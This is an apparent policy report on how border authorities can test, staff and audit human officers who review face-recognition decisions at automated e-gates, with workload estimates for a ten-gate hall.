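Researchers use simple versions of this test to find volunteers who aren't paying attention. In the experiments by Kokje and colleagues, each block included a man and a woman whom the AI had supposedly matched. In one experiment, the researchers excluded two of the 80 volunteers for failing these checks too often. Such an obvious test shows only whether someone is looking at the screen, so the authority needs difficult pairs to measure whether an officer can catch a lookalike.

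The main reason to insert test cases is to measure officers' performance. Tests would also make mismatches less rare, but at one test in every 100 faces, probably not by enough to matter, since even bursts of frequent mismatches have done little to counter the low-prevalence effect. At that rate, an officer who compares 12 faces a minute for half an hour would see about four tests, which would take about 20 seconds in total. Estimating a 50% catch rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 tests.

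The software has to announce each test as soon as the officer responds, or the officer may dismiss a real impostor as another test. The test pictures must also look like those from the gate, because if the camera view shows an empty gate, the officer will recognise the test without looking at the faces.

Feedback on these tests could teach officers what they miss, which they rarely learn from real crossings. It needs to cover cases where the machine is wrong, unlike the feedback in the third Kent experiment. Even then it may not help, since feedback made the low-prevalence effect worse in one experiment.

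Rotation needs no extra staff if officers can swap between monitoring and other duties, only enough people trained for both. Recommended limits of 30 minutes are sensible, but the evidence that rotation keeps face matching accurate is weak. In one long experiment, neither enforced rest nor a change of desk prevented accuracy from declining.

One option is to limit the number of gates per officer to what an officer has time to check. An officer who spends five seconds on each face can compare 12 a minute, and each gate admits three people a minute. That officer can keep up with at most four gates, or fewer if also watching for people who follow someone else through a gate. A ten-gate hall would then need three officers instead of one.

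None of the four measures has been proven to help catch impostors at working e-gates, so an authority that introduces one should try it at some gates first and compare the results with those from the other gates.

### Choosing officers and second reviewers

Selecting officers by face-matching ability is more promising than assigning the work by seniority. Under the proximal accuracy rule, an authority that combines officers' judgements with the machine's also needs to know which officers are close enough to the machine in accuracy to improve its results. A test of 84 pairs at 30 seconds each takes 42 minutes per officer. The authority should report errors on same-person and different-person pairs separately, since an officer can be good at one and poor at the other.

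The authority should also test how well officers work with the machine, including when it makes errors, which is safer than using a questionnaire about trust. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reanalysed the answers of 101 people from earlier experiments. Those who said they would choose a computer as their partner next time had gained 12.9 percentage points from its help, compared with 5.6 for those who preferred a person. But the researchers asked about this preference afterwards, so a good experience with the machine may have produced it.

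Selection also has drawbacks. A small airport may not have enough high scorers for every shift, and an officer with an average score may be excellent at questioning travellers. It makes sense to use the test to assign face comparisons rather than to decide who may be a border officer.

Training can't yet replace selecting officers who are good at matching faces. Short courses have achieved little, and the more promising methods, such as comparing a few inner features of the face, make each comparison slower. Before paying to train all its officers, an authority could train half of them and test everyone on new faces some months later.

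A second reviewer can help when one officer is unsure. On the second test used by Phillips and colleagues, people working alone had a mean AUC of 0.796. Averaging the ratings of randomly chosen pairs raised this to 0.874. The best possible set of pairs reached 0.961, but that is hard to achieve at work because the researchers chose those pairs after seeing everyone's answers.

The reviewer needs only the two pictures, so he could work in another room or at another airport. At six seconds each, 45 doubtful cases an hour would add less than five minutes of work. He should answer before hearing his colleague's opinion, since another person's verdict can sway him as much as a computer's. But a second reviewer adds little against morphs, because both people would see the same altered photograph.

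### Testing the algorithm with its reviewers

Buyers usually compare algorithms by their error rates, but algorithms with similar rates can differ in how easily people catch their errors. Edakoth and colleagues suggest considering this difference when choosing an algorithm whose results people will review. They also point out that the main international standards for biometric testing focus on the algorithm's accuracy and don't cover human review.

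BSI's technical report *Evaluation of examiner assisted biometric applications* gives some guidance on testing the performance of systems that rely on a human examiner's skill at one or more stages, which can include the final decision. A buyer still has to turn this guidance into a test for a particular gate and set the pass mark.

IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the US government's biometrics test centre in Maryland, recommends buying face recognition in three steps. The buyer picks candidates from NIST's results, tests them on images and groups of people like those in actual use, and chooses based on those tests. IDSL also advises checking that the version on sale is the one that was tested, because developers update their algorithms often.

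A border authority could add a human test to the second step. It would run each candidate algorithm on a large set of photographs of consenting people, collect the false matches at the threshold it intends to use, and mix them with genuine pairs. Officers would then judge the pairs on the gate's normal screen, with the algorithm's verdict displayed. If forty officers spent half an hour each, the test would take 20 hours of staff time per algorithm. It should use far more than the three pairs per range in the study by Edakoth and colleagues, because with so few, one unusually close pair of lookalikes could decide the contract.

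The test of how well reviewers catch an algorithm's false matches should come after the ordinary accuracy test. If reviewers miss 17% of one algorithm's false matches and 29% of another's, the first has a real advantage when their false match rates are equal. But a tenfold difference in false match rates would matter much more.

### Measuring the check at work

An authority can't improve the check without knowing what officers do. The US Department of Justice advises police forces to keep detailed logs of their use of face recognition for auditing. For an e-gate, a useful log would contain:

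- the score, threshold and version of the algorithm;
- whether the officer opened the two pictures, and for how long;
- his answer before and after he saw the verdict;
- the final decision and the result of any further check.

The share of machine decisions that officers overrule is hard to interpret without data on the outcomes. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement therefore didn't show that the predictions were reliable. Even if officials had disagreed more often, that wouldn't have shown that their own judgements were better.

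The log will be most complete for travellers whom officers stop, because a further check usually establishes who they are. When an officer overrules a refusal and lets someone in, nobody normally learns whether the decision was right. The authority could send one in 20 of these travellers, chosen at random, for a fingerprint check if their passports contain prints. This would delay some honest people, but it would show whether officers were letting impostors in.

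Logs still don't reveal impostors whom both the gate and the officer accept. To test for such failures, the authority can run covert trials in which staff try to enter on passports lent by colleagues who resemble them. Neal's inspectors watched officers work, but these trials would measure whether officers stop impostors.

It is better to test the gate and the officer separately. Showing with 95% confidence that a gate's false match rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts with no false matches, so the gate is better tested in a laboratory with stored images. To test the officers, the authority could set a gate to accept the tester regardless of the match score. If officers stopped five of 50 testers, the catch rate would be 10%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 22%. At half an hour per attempt, the trial would take 25 hours of testers' time.

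Senior managers would have to authorise the trial in advance and have someone ready to intercept testers beyond the gate. The testers should come from another airport so that officers don't recognise them. The authority should use the results to assess the arrangement before blaming individuals, because an officer with two seconds per traveller may have had no real chance to notice the tester.

### A ten-gate hall

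Suppose 1,800 travellers an hour use ten gates in one hall. On pictures taken there, the algorithm refuses 1% of honest travellers and narrowly accepts another 1%. Chip problems, database alerts and mistakes in using the gate stop a further 4%. Assume the law allows supervised gates to open without an officer approving each crossing.

The gates send everyone they refuse to a desk, along with the narrow matches and one in 200 of all travellers, chosen at random from those they accepted clearly. The workload would be roughly:

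| Reason for going to the desk | Travellers per hour | Seconds each | Minutes of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face refused | 18 | 60 | 18 |
| Narrow match | 18 | 60 | 18 |
| Random check | 9 | 60 | 9 |
| Other problem | 72 | 45 | 54 |
| Total | 117 | | 99 |

Two desk officers could do this, though they would be busy 83% of the time and need help when flights land together. For the 45 travellers in the first three rows, the officer compares the faces and records an answer before the screen shows why the traveller is there. If the officer answers "different", a second reviewer compares the pictures separately, and the traveller goes to the second line if doubt remains. If the gate refused the face but the officer answers "same", the traveller still needs matching fingerprints, a new photograph that passes the comparison, or other good evidence of identity.

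A third officer monitors the gates for misuse, faults and people following one another through, but isn't responsible for comparing every face. A fourth walks the hall, helps people and looks for travellers who may need protection. The third and fourth officers swap roles every 30 minutes, and a fifth covers breaks and busy periods. Between travellers, the desk officers also judge ten test pairs an hour, which takes about a minute in total.

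To estimate the benefit, imagine 100 well-chosen lookalikes. The gates refuse 80, match 12 narrowly and match eight clearly. Desk officers use the extra evidence to stop 90% of those refused, and they stop 60% of the narrow matches. The random checks will almost certainly miss the other eight. About 21 impostors get in, compared with 28 if the gates had admitted the narrow matches without a check.

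These catch rates are invented, and the authority would have to replace them with results from test pairs and covert trials. If officers turned out to stop only 20% of the narrow matches, the 18 extra checks an hour would stop two or three of the 100 lookalikes instead of seven. The authority should then require new evidence of identity from travellers with narrow matches too.
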